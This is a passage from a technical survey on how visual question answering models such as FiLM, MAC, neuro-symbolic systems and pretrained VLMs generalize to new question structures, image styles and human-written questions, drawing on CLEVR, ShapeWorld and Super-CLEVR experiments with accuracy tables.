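In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) looked for the same weakness by varying the questions and leaving the images alone. They used a gap in CLEVR's question templates. CLEVR identifies objects with spatial phrases, such as "left of the brown cube", and matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube". Its templates nest spatial phrases, use them in comparisons, and join them with "and" or "or", but they use matching phrases only in simple questions with no other relation. In an earlier version of the paper, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why.

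Bahdanau and colleagues wrote seven new templates that put matching phrases where CLEVR has only spatial ones. One question asks whether another rubber object of the same size as the gray cylinder has the same color as the tiny shiny block. CLEVR's training questions contain every word and operation in it, but never in this arrangement. Each template has 3,600 test questions about ordinary CLEVR images. For comparison, they also scored each model on the most similar CLEVR questions, which have a spatial phrase in the same position.

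The table gives average percent accuracy on CLEVR and on four of the seven new types. In the nested type, a matching phrase contains a spatial one, as in "the same material as the object to the left of the blue thing".

| Model | CLEVR | Nested | Comparison | "Or" | "And" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiLM | 97.0 | 93.4 | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 98.5 | 99.0 | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
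| Neuro-symbolic system | 100 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |
| Module network | 97.9 | 95.6 | 89.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Module network, given correct programs | 97.9 | 98.1 | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Redesigned module network, given correct programs | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |

On the most similar CLEVR questions, every model in the table scored at least 91 percent on each of these four types. All of them also did well on the new nested questions, so a new arrangement didn't always make the models fail. But the "or" questions have only three possible answers, all equally common, so FiLM's 34.4 percent is about what guessing would give.

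The module network's results are surprising because its modules are designed to be recombined freely. Some of its errors came from mistranslating questions into programs, but even when Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct program, it answered fewer than half of the "or" questions correctly. They suspected that the modules passed too much information to one another. Each module outputs a full grid of numbers, so the next module can come to depend on details specific to the modules that preceded it in training. In their redesigned version, each module passes on only a single short list of numbers, and the network answered the "or" questions almost as accurately as similar CLEVR questions.

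They then tested how easily a little more training could fix the failures. They took 36 questions of each new type, 252 in all, mixed many copies of them into the original training set, and trained three of the models further. MAC's accuracy rose from 75.2 to 91.3 percent on the "or" questions and from 63.7 to 93.0 percent on the "and" questions, but only to 80.7 percent on comparisons. The neuro-symbolic system scored 100 percent on all seven types when it was given the correct programs for the new examples. When it had to find programs by trial and error, it stayed at 51.2 percent on the "and" questions because the right programs never came up in its search.

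The 252 questions are a tiny addition to CLEVR's original training set. The models could not have learned what "the same size as" means from so few examples alone, so they had already learned something about the phrase that was useful in the new questions, though not enough to answer them without further training.

### Spatial statements in ShapeWorld

CLEVR mixes spatial questions with many others, so it is hard to tell how well a network has learned the relations themselves. Kuhnle and Copestake's (2017) *ShapeWorld* introduced a program that can generate data for one kind of statement at a time. It draws flat colored shapes on a black background and pairs each picture with a sentence such as "A white circle is above a pentagon", which the network must judge true or false. In the first tests, VQA networks were right only about 60 percent of the time on spatial statements, where guessing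 gives 50 percent. A network trained just to name shapes and colors was right about 98 percent of the time, so the difficulty was not in recognizing the shapes.

FiLM's results were much more uneven than its CLEVR score would suggest. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) trained the network from scratch on each kind of statement, using 500,000 examples each time. It learned number statements and quantifiers such as "more than half" almost perfectly, but its accuracy stayed at about 51 percent on relational statements, which covered position, size, shade, shape and color.

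The same network reached about 95 percent on these statements if it first trained on pictures with just two objects. Mixing the simple pictures into the training set also worked in some proportions, but accuracy stayed at chance when they made up 45 or 60 percent of the mixture. CLEVR's easier questions may therefore have helped networks learn its harder ones. These results also make it risky to conclude from one failed training run that an architecture can't represent a relation.

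In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (2019), Kuhnle and Copestake compared four networks from the CLEVR literature on spatial statements alone, using pictures of four to ten shapes. FiLM partly learned to handle statements like "X is to the left of Y", but its accuracy reached only about 77 percent, and the relation network's reached 74 percent. But both scored around 97 percent on statements like "The leftmost circle is gray".

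FiLM was right 95 percent of the time on statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape", but only around 66 percent of the time on statements like "A square is above a circle". Both use the same relation, so the network must have been able to judge "above" in at least some cases. Kuhnle and Copestake thought that mentioning two different shapes caused the difficulty, but left the reason for future work.

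They also tested which parts of the networks were responsible for success. FiLM and the relation network both receive a map that gives each grid cell its coordinates. Adding this map to another network brought it roughly level with the relation network, and taking it out of the relation network removed its advantage. Comparing every pair of cells made no measurable difference. This weakens Santoro and colleagues' explanation of their CLEVR result, at least for simple spatial statements, because the coordinates seem to have mattered more than the built-in comparisons.

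Some spatial relations carry over well when the network has no sentence to interpret. In *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Du (2019) trained a plain image network on 2,400 pictures to identify whether the brighter of two shapes was to the left or right of the darker one. The network was 96 to 100 percent accurate on shapes that were larger, smaller or more irregular than any in training. Networks that judged which of two shapes was bigger were only 74 to 86 percent accurate when the sizes were outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion about deep learning from their experiments as a whole, even though their left-right results were nearly perfect.

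### Same or different

The relation "same" is useful for testing abstraction because it doesn't depend on any particular appearance. A network that has learned it should be able to compare two objects of a kind it has never seen. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, describe the earlier evidence as mostly negative. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained from scratch tended to memorize the training pictures. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that networks pretrained on photographs could judge new shapes only if these resembled the shapes used to train them on the same-different task.

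Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of objects and pretraining. They made one dataset each of random closed squiggles, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each picture showed two objects that were either identical or different. They trained each model on 6,400 pictures from one dataset, then tested it on new objects from all four.

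Networks trained from scratch on the squiggles performed at chance, as in the earlier work. The best results came from a vision transformer pretrained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions. A transformer can compare distant parts of a picture from its first layer, while a convolutional network combines them only in later layers. After training on squiggles, the CLIP transformer scored 97.7 percent on characters, 99.1 percent on colored shapes and 96.7 percent on photographs. These are medians of five training runs, one of which did much worse.

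The same pretrained transformer did far worse in the opposite direction. After training on photographs, it scored 99.8 percent on colored shapes, but 68 percent on characters and 50 percent on squiggles. The characters and squiggles have no color or texture, so a model has to compare outlines. The simplest training images therefore produced the best transfer, whereas we would expect them to produce the worst if artificial images were the main problem.

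Tartaglini and colleagues tested what the models were comparing by showing them pairs that matched in some respects but not others. After training on colored shapes, the CLIP transformer classified 89 percent of pairs with the same color and texture but different outlines as "same", compared with 2 percent after training on plain gray shapes. Different objects in the colored training set always differed in color, texture and outline, so a network could give the right answer for every training picture without comparing outlines.

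They also tested the models on 1,024 rendered pictures of solid objects on a table. The objects were rotated and lit so that even two copies of the same object had different pixels. Without training on such pictures, the CLIP transformers scored between 80 and 90 percent, while the other models failed to generalize consistently. So these transformers were doing more than checking whether small image patches were identical.

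*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) examined how vision transformers process the same-or-different task and the harder task of determining whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. In several of the pretrained models, but not all, early layers processed the individual objects and later layers processed the relation between them. This is evidence that some networks represent a relation separately from the objects in it, and it is more direct than a test score.

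### Does a failed recombination mean a missing concept?

A model can fail to understand a sentence even when it has the relations the sentence uses. The neuro-symbolic system in the CLOSURE experiments has hand-written rules for "same size" and "and", which are correct by construction, yet it answered only a third of the "and" questions correctly. The mistakes came from the network that translates questions into programs. Similarly, a model that fails on "red cube" doesn't necessarily lack the concept "red" or "cube".

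Sometimes a model fails on a new type of question because it never learned to output the right answer. Jayram and colleagues trained a network on every type of CLEVR question except counting, and its accuracy on counting was zero. None of its training questions had a number as the answer, so it would have scored zero even if it had worked out how many objects there were.

Another reply is that the training data didn't determine which rule the model should learn. In the color-swap experiment, "cubes are never red" was true of every training image. Perez and colleagues note that learning such a regularity helps a network reduce its training error. For instance, when a cube's color is hard to make out, a network that rules out red will guess better. Similarly, nothing in CLEVR shows how a matching phrase works after "or". The intended rule fits the training examples, but so do others, and nothing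 in the training procedure favors the intended one.

If this reply is right, separately trained copies of the same model should agree on the training domain but disagree outside it, depending on which rule each copy learned. Bahdanau and colleagues found this pattern in the neuro-symbolic system, which scored 100 percent on CLEVR in essentially every run, while its accuracy on the new "or" questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs. Training data that rule out the wrong rules should also help, as the gray shapes did in the same-or-different experiment.

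The amount of missing data seems to matter too. Kuhnle and colleagues withheld only six pairs of shape and color, such as red squares, from FiLM's training, and its accuracy on simple statements stayed at 99.9 percent in a test that included those pairs. The color swap withheld half the colors for both cubes and cylinders, which made the unintended rule much more useful. When the ShapeWorld pictures contained only one object, accuracy fell to 87.2 percent even with six pairs missing. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that training on such simple pictures did too little to make the network treat shape and color separately.

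People would probably choose the intended rule in these experiments, but they have seen red cubes and heard "or" in many sentences. A network trained only on CLEVR lacks that experience. Pretraining provides some of it, which may be why the CLIP transformer could generalize "same" when networks trained from scratch could not. But even the pretrained model needed thousands of examples of the task, while Tartaglini and colleagues cite evidence that infants need fewer than ten.

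Ambiguous training data can explain why a model fails in a new domain, but its answers there are still wrong. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. FiLM's training set of relational statements in ShapeWorld contained half a million examples of the intended rule, yet the network remained at chance on new examples of the same kind. Until it was trained on easier pictures, it learned no useful rule at all, not even a different one that fit the data equally well.

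## What happens when such a model meets other images and questions?

Researchers have run two experiments on how these models handle new images and questions, and people often confuse them. In the first, they take a network's design, train it from scratch on a new dataset and test it there. The network keeps nothing it learned about blocks, so a good score shows only that the design is flexible. In the second, they keep the trained weights and run the network on a dataset it has never seen. Only the second experiment tests whether understanding carries over. The networks in both experiments predate general-purpose VLMs, so their scores are out of date, but these networks are the kind of model the Rochester critics were arguing about.

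### Retraining one design on each dataset

By 2019, some VQA researchers were building algorithms for photographs and others for synthetic scenes, and few tested their work on both. *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2019) compared five leading algorithms on eight datasets, five of photographs and three based on CLEVR. UpDn, QCG and BAN came from work on photographs, and MAC and the relation network came from work on CLEVR. All five received the same kind of input, a list of regions that an object detector had picked out of the image.

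The table gives percent accuracy on CLEVR and on VQA v2, a standard collection of human-written questions about photographs. The two datasets use different scoring rules, so scores are comparable only within a column. RAMEN is a sixth algorithm, which Shrestha and colleagues designed themselves.

| Algorithm | Designed for | VQA v2 | CLEVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn | photographs | 64.6 | 80.0 |
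| QCG | photographs | 57.1 | 46.7 |
| BAN | photographs | 67.4 | 90.8 |
| MAC | synthetic scenes | 54.4 | 98.0 |
| Relation network | synthetic scenes | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| RAMEN | both | 66.0 | 96.9 |

MAC had the best score on CLEVR and the worst on VQA v2. It also scored below all three photograph algorithms on four of the five photograph datasets. Of these three, BAN did fairly well on CLEVR, UpDn did much worse, and QCG failed. QCG scored 46.7 percent, about what a network can get without the picture. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CLEVR's questions alone, and it reached 47.0 percent. QCG represents a picture as a graph of interacting objects, which ought to suit CLEVR, so its training may have gone wrong.

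RAMEN is simpler than most competing models. It attaches the question to each region of the picture and passes every region through the same small network. A recurrent network then goes through the results one at a time and builds a summary, which a classifier uses to pick the answer. RAMEN came first or second on every dataset and had the highest average. When Shrestha and colleagues removed the early step that attaches the question to each region, accuracy fell by about 19 points on CLEVR but only 4 on VQA v2. They suspected that researchers had over-engineered some of the other designs to exploit biases in the datasets used to develop them.

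These results are about architectures, which Kane and colleagues had already granted would probably carry over. The results are a little less favorable than that, since most of the designs did noticeably worse outside the kind of dataset they were built for, but RAMEN shows that one design could do well on both synthetic and natural images. The results don't show whether a RAMEN network trained on CLEVR could answer a question about a photo of a kitchen.

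Shrestha and colleagues did try one set of trained weights on a new kind of image. They had planned to use a single object detector throughout, trained on photographs from Visual Genome, but it did not transfer well to CLEVR's images, so they trained a separate detector for those. This transfer was from real pictures to synthetic ones, and a person would find CLEVR's plain shapes much easier to pick out than the objects in most photographs.

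### Moving trained weights to another dataset

Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021) tested the critics' argument experimentally in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*. They first measured how much nine visual question answering (VQA) datasets differ from one another. For each dataset, they used a network pretrained on photographs to turn each of 10,000 images into a list of numbers. The network's last layer captures mostly what is in a picture, and an earlier layer captures mostly its surface appearance. They also represented 10,000 questions as numbers, using a pretrained language model for meaning and 20 simple statistics, such as length and the number of prepositions, for grammar.

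They then compared the two sets of lists with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If x and x′ are items from one dataset and y and y′ are items from the other, then

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the datasets are indistinguishable, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If items are more similar to others in their own dataset than to items in the other dataset, the result is positive. By this measure, CLEVR was an outlier in both images and questions.

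Zhang and colleagues next trained two networks, MAC and LXMERT, on one dataset and tested them on another. LXMERT is a transformer pretrained on a large collection of images and text. To make the test possible, they gave every network the same list of 1,000 answers, the most common ones across five datasets. For each training dataset, the table shows how far it was from VQA v2 and how accurate the networks were on VQA v2 after training. VQA Abstract has clip-art scenes with questions written by people.

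| Training dataset | Image content (MMD) | Question meaning (MMD) | Question grammar (MMD) | MAC on VQA v2 | LXMERT on VQA v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA v2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.3% | 67.6% |
| GQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 35.6% | 51.5% |
| VQA Abstract | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 31.7% | 34.6% |
| Visual Genome | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 23.1% | 31.4% |
| CLEVR | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 18.7% | 34.8% |

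After training on CLEVR, MAC answered fewer than one in five questions about photographs correctly. When trained on VQA v2 and tested on CLEVR, MAC scored 29.8 percent and LXMERT scored 31.6 percent. Both scores are below the 42 percent that can be reached on CLEVR by ignoring the picture and giving the most common answer to each type of question. The critics' prediction was therefore nearly right for networks that were not retrained.

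But artificial images can't be the whole explanation. MAC and LXMERT both did better on photographs after training on clip art than after training on the real photographs of Visual Genome. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude in the slides for their paper that both networks were more sensitive to differences in images than in questions. Results from the reverse direction support this. After training on VQA v2, LXMERT kept about 90 percent of its normal accuracy on Visual Genome but only about 61 percent on VQA Abstract.

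Differences in the datasets' answers probably explain much of the disagreement. "Yes" and "no" are the two most common answers in VQA v2, VQA Abstract and CLEVR, but neither is among the top five in Visual Genome. A network trained on Visual Genome has therefore had little training on the answers it needs most often on VQA v2. The shared "yes" and "no" answers may also be why CLEVR looks like a reasonable source for LXMERT. LXMERT's other scores are also somewhat inflated because its pretraining included some data from GQA and VQA v2.

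### Changing only the pictures or only the wording

To separate the effects of images and questions, Zhang and colleagues made altered copies of CLEVR. They restyled the images with a network that imitates an artwork's style, then restored the original colors so the answers stayed correct. They also had a language model paraphrase the questions. In one example, "tiny matte cylinder" became "small dull cylinder", though CLEVR's questions never use the word "dull". The visual-reasoning networks they tested had trained only on the original CLEVR.

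| Model | Original CLEVR | Paraphrased questions | Restyled images | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSCL (neuro-symbolic) | 98.0 | not tested | 71.0 | not tested |
| TbD (module network) | 99.1 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 36.1 |
| MAC | 93.4 | 52.2 | 45.9 | 28.1 |
| LXMERT | 94.8 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 36.6 |
| Relation network | 93.7 | 49.6 | 20.5 | 19.1 |

Paraphrasing lowered the score of every network tested with it to between 49 and 54 percent, only slightly above that of a network that never sees the picture. LXMERT did best, but only barely better than networks without language pretraining. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues describe no check that each one kept the original meaning, so bad paraphrases may explain some of the drop.

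Zhang and colleagues checked the restyled pictures more directly by training networks on them with the correct answers. With this training, MAC reached 88.6 percent in a second style, so most of the information needed to answer the questions had survived. The researchers concluded that neuro-symbolic models cope best with changes in appearance because these models separate perception from reasoning. The result depends on the style, though, since NSCL fell to about 60 percent in the second one, roughly level with MAC and LXMERT. TbD's robustness is hard to judge because the paper gives two very different scores, 36.3 and 70.4 percent, for what appears to be the same style.

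Training on photographs seemed to make MAC less sensitive to changes in visual style. When it was trained on VQA v2 and tested on restyled pictures, its accuracy fell from 54.0 to 41.0 percent, a much smaller drop than on CLEVR. The more varied training pictures may have made it less dependent on one style. It may also have relied less on the pictures, since VQA v2 answers can fairly often be guessed from the question alone.

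Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix this with domain adaptation, which uses pictures from the new domain but none of the answers. They first train an image encoder on pictures from both domains. A small classifier learns to predict which domain each picture came from, while the encoder learns features that make the classifier fail. A penalty keeps those features close to the original ones to help the encoder retain useful information. The VQA network then trains on ordinary CLEVR questions using this encoder.

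In the second style, this raised NSCL from 59.7 to 68.6 percent, about a quarter of the way to the 95.9 percent it reached when trained on the restyled pictures with answers. MAC recovered about a tenth of its loss and the relation network about a twentieth, while LXMERT got worse. The gains between real datasets were marginal.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of labeled data worked much better. Without any adaptation, the relation network scored 44.8 percent on the second style, which is worse than answering without looking at the picture. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the labeled data in that style, it scored 77.1 percent, while a copy trained from scratch on the same tenth reached only 61.5 percent. Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch for three of the other four models, but not for MAC. So CLEVR training had left something useful in these networks, even in the relation network,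 whose score before fine-tuning suggested that nothing had carried over.

### Super-CLEVR's four controlled changes

Restyling changes the whole picture, while Super-CLEVR's vehicle scenes allow more specific changes. For each of four factors, Li and colleagues made three versions of the dataset, then trained a model on one version and tested it on the others.

To vary visual complexity, they began with plain vehicles, gave some parts their own colors and materials, and then added textures such as stripes. To vary question redundancy, they either removed all unnecessary details from the questions or added as many as possible. They varied the distribution of concepts by making some shapes, colors and materials common and others rare. In the most uneven version, each item was half as common as the one ranked above it. Last, they varied how shapes and colors were combined, so that some vehicles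 came mostly in certain colors.

Li and colleagues tested FiLM, NSCL and two models not yet introduced here, MDETR and NSVQA. *MDETR* (2021) describes a transformer pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs to find the objects that a text mentions. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) describes NSVQA, a neuro-symbolic system in which a network lists the objects in the picture with their properties, and ordinary code runs the question's program on that list.

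NSVQA's weakness is that it keeps only the most likely label for each object. Suppose a question asks about the large bus, and the network gives one vehicle a 60 percent chance of being a bus and a 30 percent chance of being large. It gives another a 90 percent chance of being large and a 45 percent chance of being a bus, slightly less than its chance of being a truck. NSVQA labels the vehicles "small bus" and "large truck", so the program finds no large bus and fails.

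Li and colleagues' own model, P-NSVQA, keeps the probabilities and multiplies them at each step of the program. The first vehicle scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The program continues with the second, which is the more plausible large bus because its high probability for size makes up for a slightly low one for shape.

Spatial relations become probabilities as well. If the reference object is centered at horizontal position x in the picture and another object at x′, the probability that the other object is to the left is

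1 / (1 + e^(−0.02 × (x − x′ + 20)))

An object 100 pixels to the left gets a probability of 0.92, and one 100 pixels to the right gets 0.17. The formula for "behind" is the same but uses height in the picture. P-NSVQA therefore judges "behind" without estimating depth, yet it answered 96 percent of questions correctly on the standard version of Super-CLEVR. This supports the earlier suspicion that a network can do very well on this kind of answer key by comparing heights in the image.

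The table gives accuracy before and after one large change for each factor. The left number is for test data similar to the training data, except in the third row, where it is for common concepts.

| Change from training to test | FiLM | MDETR | NSCL | NSVQA | P-NSVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain to textured vehicles | 60.0 → 56.0 | 93.4 → 79.7 | 95.1 → 76.9 | 95.2 → 73.1 | 96.8 → 79.8 |
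| Much redundant detail to none | 71.5 → 53.5 | 90.4 → 66.3 | 91.2 → 90.3 | 92.8 → 92.7 | 95.7 → 95.4 |
| Common to rare concepts | 61.6 → 50.1 | 87.5 → 60.9 | 90.2 → 60.6 | 92.5 → 75.3 | 95.9 → 82.7 |
| Skewed to free color pairings | 60.6 → 57.0 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 87.2 → 82.5 | 90.0 → 90.1 | 94.5 → 94.0 |

To compare robustness, Li and colleagues divided the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy, so a fall from 90 to 60 percent counts as a loss of one third. By this measure, P-NSVQA did best on redundancy, concept distribution and color pairings. Redundant words hardly affect a system that runs a program, because they only add filtering steps that don't change the answer. Separating object detection from reasoning also helps with rare concepts. The detector may recognize a rare vehicle less reliably, but the code that counts or compares vehicles isn't biased toward common answers.

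When visual complexity changed, FiLM and MDETR lost proportionally less accuracy than the other systems. Li and colleagues suggest that the other systems' simple modules process difficult pictures less well. Keeping the detector's probabilities, as P-NSVQA does, reduced NSVQA's losses but couldn't remove them, because the detector's training images included no striped buses. However, FiLM had little accuracy to lose, and P-NSVQA was at least as accurate as MDETR even on textured vehicles. Training on textured vehicles also prepared models for plain ones. P-NSVQA trained this way scored 96.4 percent on plain vehicles, almost as high as when it was trained on them.

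The evidence on color pairings is weaker than it looks. The largest losses came in models trained on freely paired colors, for which no pairing in the test was new. In that case NSVQA fell from 92.8 to 78.7 percent, almost exactly as much as it did when its test pictures gained textures, so the test pictures may have differed in more than color. When the pairings were less familiar, as in the last row of the table, the scores of both versions of NSVQA changed little.

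Li and colleagues also tested the effect of redundancy on GQA, which uses photographs, by removing unnecessary details from its questions. MDETR again lost much more accuracy than the neuro-symbolic systems, but it remained more accurate than P-NSVQA because it had started at 61.7 percent on the original questions, compared with 39.7 percent for P-NSVQA. NSVQA, which doesn't use probabilities, scored 39.6 percent, so the advantage P-NSVQA had over it on synthetic vehicles almost disappeared on GQA.

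### Questions written by people

All of these questions came from templates, except the paraphrases and those in the photograph and clip-art datasets. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans to test ordinary language on familiar pictures. They asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for a smart robot but could be answered from CLEVR's usual list of answers. Three workers then answered each question, and the team dropped those that most of the three got wrong. About 32,000 questions remained, including 17,817 for training.

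Some human questions simply reword CLEVR questions. Others use the same operations with a different meaning, since people don't use "left" and "right" as they are defined in CLEVR's answer key. Others need new skills, such as noticing a reflection. The table gives percent accuracy for models trained on CLEVR, before and after fine-tuning on the human questions. Perez and colleagues reported the FiLM scores, and the last two rows come from later work.

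| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network without the picture | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Attention network | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Module network | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| MDETR | 59.9 | 81.7 |

Before fine-tuning, FiLM's accuracy on the human-written questions was 41 points below its CLEVR score, though the images were of the same kind. A higher CLEVR score also did not guarantee a higher score on these questions. In the comparison by Shrestha and colleagues, BAN scored 60.2 percent on them and MAC 50.2 percent, although MAC was 7 points ahead on CLEVR. The MDETR paper credits a pretrained language model for MDETR's lead before fine-tuning, but MDETR was only 2.5 points ahead of MAC in the table.

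The gains from fine-tuning are more informative, because for both FiLM and the module network, researchers updated only the part that processes the question and left the part that processes the picture as it was after CLEVR training. FiLM still gained 19 points, using a question set about one fortieth the size of CLEVR's training set. Afterwards it could answer some questions about reflections, partly hidden objects and the object farthest to the right. It still had trouble with hypothetical questions, such as which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed. The module network improved less, and Johnson and colleagues note that it often failed when its fixed set of modules had nothing close to the operation a question needed.

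These results suggest that the trained networks could recognize more in an image than people could ask them about. *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (2024), by Kim, Cho and colleagues, uses this ability without fine-tuning. Its system, CoQAH, connects an MDETR network trained on CLEVR to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 receives the human question and a description of CLEVR's question format, but not the picture. It asks the MDETR network up to twenty template questions, one at a time, and answers the human question when it has enough information.

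For example, one person asked whether the cyan balls were the same size. GPT-4 sent the network two questions, first whether there was a large cyan ball and then whether there was a small one. Both answers were yes, so it concluded the sizes differed. The system also checks that each question makes sense. Before requesting the color of a small object, it checks whether there is one and how many there are, because a network trained only on well-posed questions will name a color even if the object doesn't exist.

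CoQAH answered 74.3 percent of the human questions correctly, compared with 59.5 percent for the same MDETR network on its own. A version of GPT-4 that could see the picture scored 60.1 percent, so GPT-4 alone doesn't explain the improvement. On a small sample of the questions, Kim and colleagues removed the description of the template format, so that GPT-4 asked MDETR questions in its own words. Accuracy fell from 75.8 to about 36 percent, although only the phrasing had changed and MDETR had the same pictures and trained weights.

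The most common cause of CoQAH's mistakes was GPT-4, which omitted an important question or drew a conclusion too soon in 48 percent of cases. The MDETR network gave a wrong answer in 25 percent, and in 11 percent no series of template questions could have answered the original question.

Template questions also limited a network trained on real images. Kim and colleagues trained it on template questions about chest X-rays, then tested it on questions written by clinicians and trainees. On questions with a fixed choice of answers, it scored 59.5 percent on one dataset and 69.4 percent on another. With GPT-4 asking the questions, the scores rose to 67.5 and 73.9 percent.

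### Which kinds of novelty did the most damage?

Accuracy fell most when everything changed at once. MAC lost about two thirds of its normal accuracy when it moved between CLEVR and photographs in either direction. Separate tests on CLEVR help explain this drop. MAC lost about half its accuracy when either the pictures were restyled or the questions were paraphrased, and 70 percent when both were changed.

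The single changes are harder to rank because researchers chose how strong to make each one. A gentler style or a worse paraphrase would have changed the order. In Super-CLEVR, rare concepts caused the largest losses for most models, but only after training on a very uneven dataset. Redundant detail seriously hurt FiLM and MDETR but barely affected systems that ran explicit programs. New pairings of shape and color did less harm in Super-CLEVR than the stricter color swap did in CLEVR.

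Lost accuracy was also easier to recover after some changes than others. New wording caused some of the largest losses, but fine-tuning the language part of a network recovered much of the accuracy, and GPT-4 recovered a good deal without new training. Losses from new appearance were harder to recover. Using unlabeled pictures recovered a quarter of the loss at best, and the larger improvements needed answers from the new domain.

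The claim of "no carry-over" therefore fits the networks used without fine-tuning much better than the fine-tuned ones. The critics were right that CLEVR teaches very little ordinary English, but CoQAH made up for this without a large new collection of questions about blocks, because GPT-4 had already learned English elsewhere.

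## Does synthetic training help pretrained models on real photographs and video?

CLEVR training did little for MAC on photographs partly because MAC had to learn nearly everything about answering questions from CLEVR. Researchers now mostly start with a model that can already answer questions about photographs, fine-tune it on synthetic scenes, and test whether it improves on real ones. It usually does, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the gains depend heavily on the type of question, and counting sometimes gets worse.

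### Adding rendered rooms to a set of photographs

An earlier approach mixed rendered pictures into a training set of photographs. Cascante-Bonilla, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *SimVQA* to teach a network to count objects in photographs. Their network had no large-scale pretraining on images and text, although the detector that supplied its image regions had learned from photographs. The rendered pictures came from Hypersim, a collection of detailed computer-made interiors, and ThreeDWorld, a simulator that lets a program place objects in rooms.

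They removed all the counting questions from the training set of VQA v2 and trained the network on the remaining 378,018 questions. It then scored 6.1 percent on real questions with numeric answers, most of which involve counting. Adding about 63,000 counting questions on the rendered pictures raised this to 25.0 percent and left accuracy on other questions unchanged. A network trained on VQA v2's own counting questions scored 42.7 percent. Some of the improvement probably came just from learning to answer with a number, which Jayram and colleagues' network never learned to do.

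Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues also tried to make the network less sensitive to the difference between photographs and renderings. The detector describes each region of a picture with a list of numbers and a label such as "chair". During training, their method took a fifth of the matching regions in a photograph and replaced their numbers with those of regions that had the same label in a rendering. For example, the network might answer a question about a real room using numbers from a simulated chair in place of those for a real one. This feature swapping raised numeric accuracy from 16.0 to 23.4 percent with the Hypersim pictures and from 21.2 to 26.8 percent with the ThreeDWorld pictures.

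The rendered pictures partly made up for missing real counting questions, but they helped less as real questions were added back to the training set. With a tenth of those questions included, feature swapping added 4.0 points with Hypersim and only 0.1 with ThreeDWorld. When Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues used all of them, adding Hypersim pictures without swapping improved accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points, depending on the image encoder, and ThreeDWorld made almost no difference.

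### Shapes on a black background

Fine-tuning a pretrained VLM can work with pictures even plainer than CLEVR's. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) divided each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and asked which of the nine regions an object was in. Each synthetic picture had one colored shape on a black background. The training set had white circles, triangles, squares and stars, and plus signs in six colors. The test set had the first four shapes in those six colors, so none of its shape-color combinations appeared in the training set. Both sets covered every position equally often.

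They fine-tuned four VLMs and CLIP on 1,296 of these pictures. CLIP can't write an answer, so they had it choose which of nine captions best matched the picture. To test transfer, they asked the same kind of question, such as "Where is the person?", about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They asked only about kinds of objects that appeared once in the photograph.

All five models reached 96 to 100 percent on the synthetic test. The table gives their accuracy on the photographs before and after fine-tuning on three training sets. The smaller real set was balanced by position and type of object. Each score after fine-tuning is an average of five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

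| Model | Before | 1,296 synthetic pictures | 1,296 balanced photo questions | 161,086 photo questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 43 ± 17 | 67 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 ± 3 | 64 ± 3 | 26 ± 1 |
| Molmo | 37 | 58 ± 5 | 45 ± 2 | 6 ± 4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 60 ± 4 | 61 ± 4 | 20 ± 8 |
| CLIP | 22 | 22 ± 9 | 36 ± 1 | 36 ± 0 |

After training on shapes, the four VLMs improved by 13 to 21 points on photographs. LLaVA-NeXT's average gain of 13 points is unreliable because it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The other three clearly improved, though they still got at least a third of the questions wrong.

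The fairest comparison is with the balanced photographs, since that training set was the same size. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did about equally well with either set. Molmo did better with the shapes, and LLaVA-NeXT did much better with the photographs. The four VLMs averaged about 57 percent accuracy after training on shapes and 59 percent after training on photographs. For this task, training on pictures that looked like the test pictures made little difference on average.

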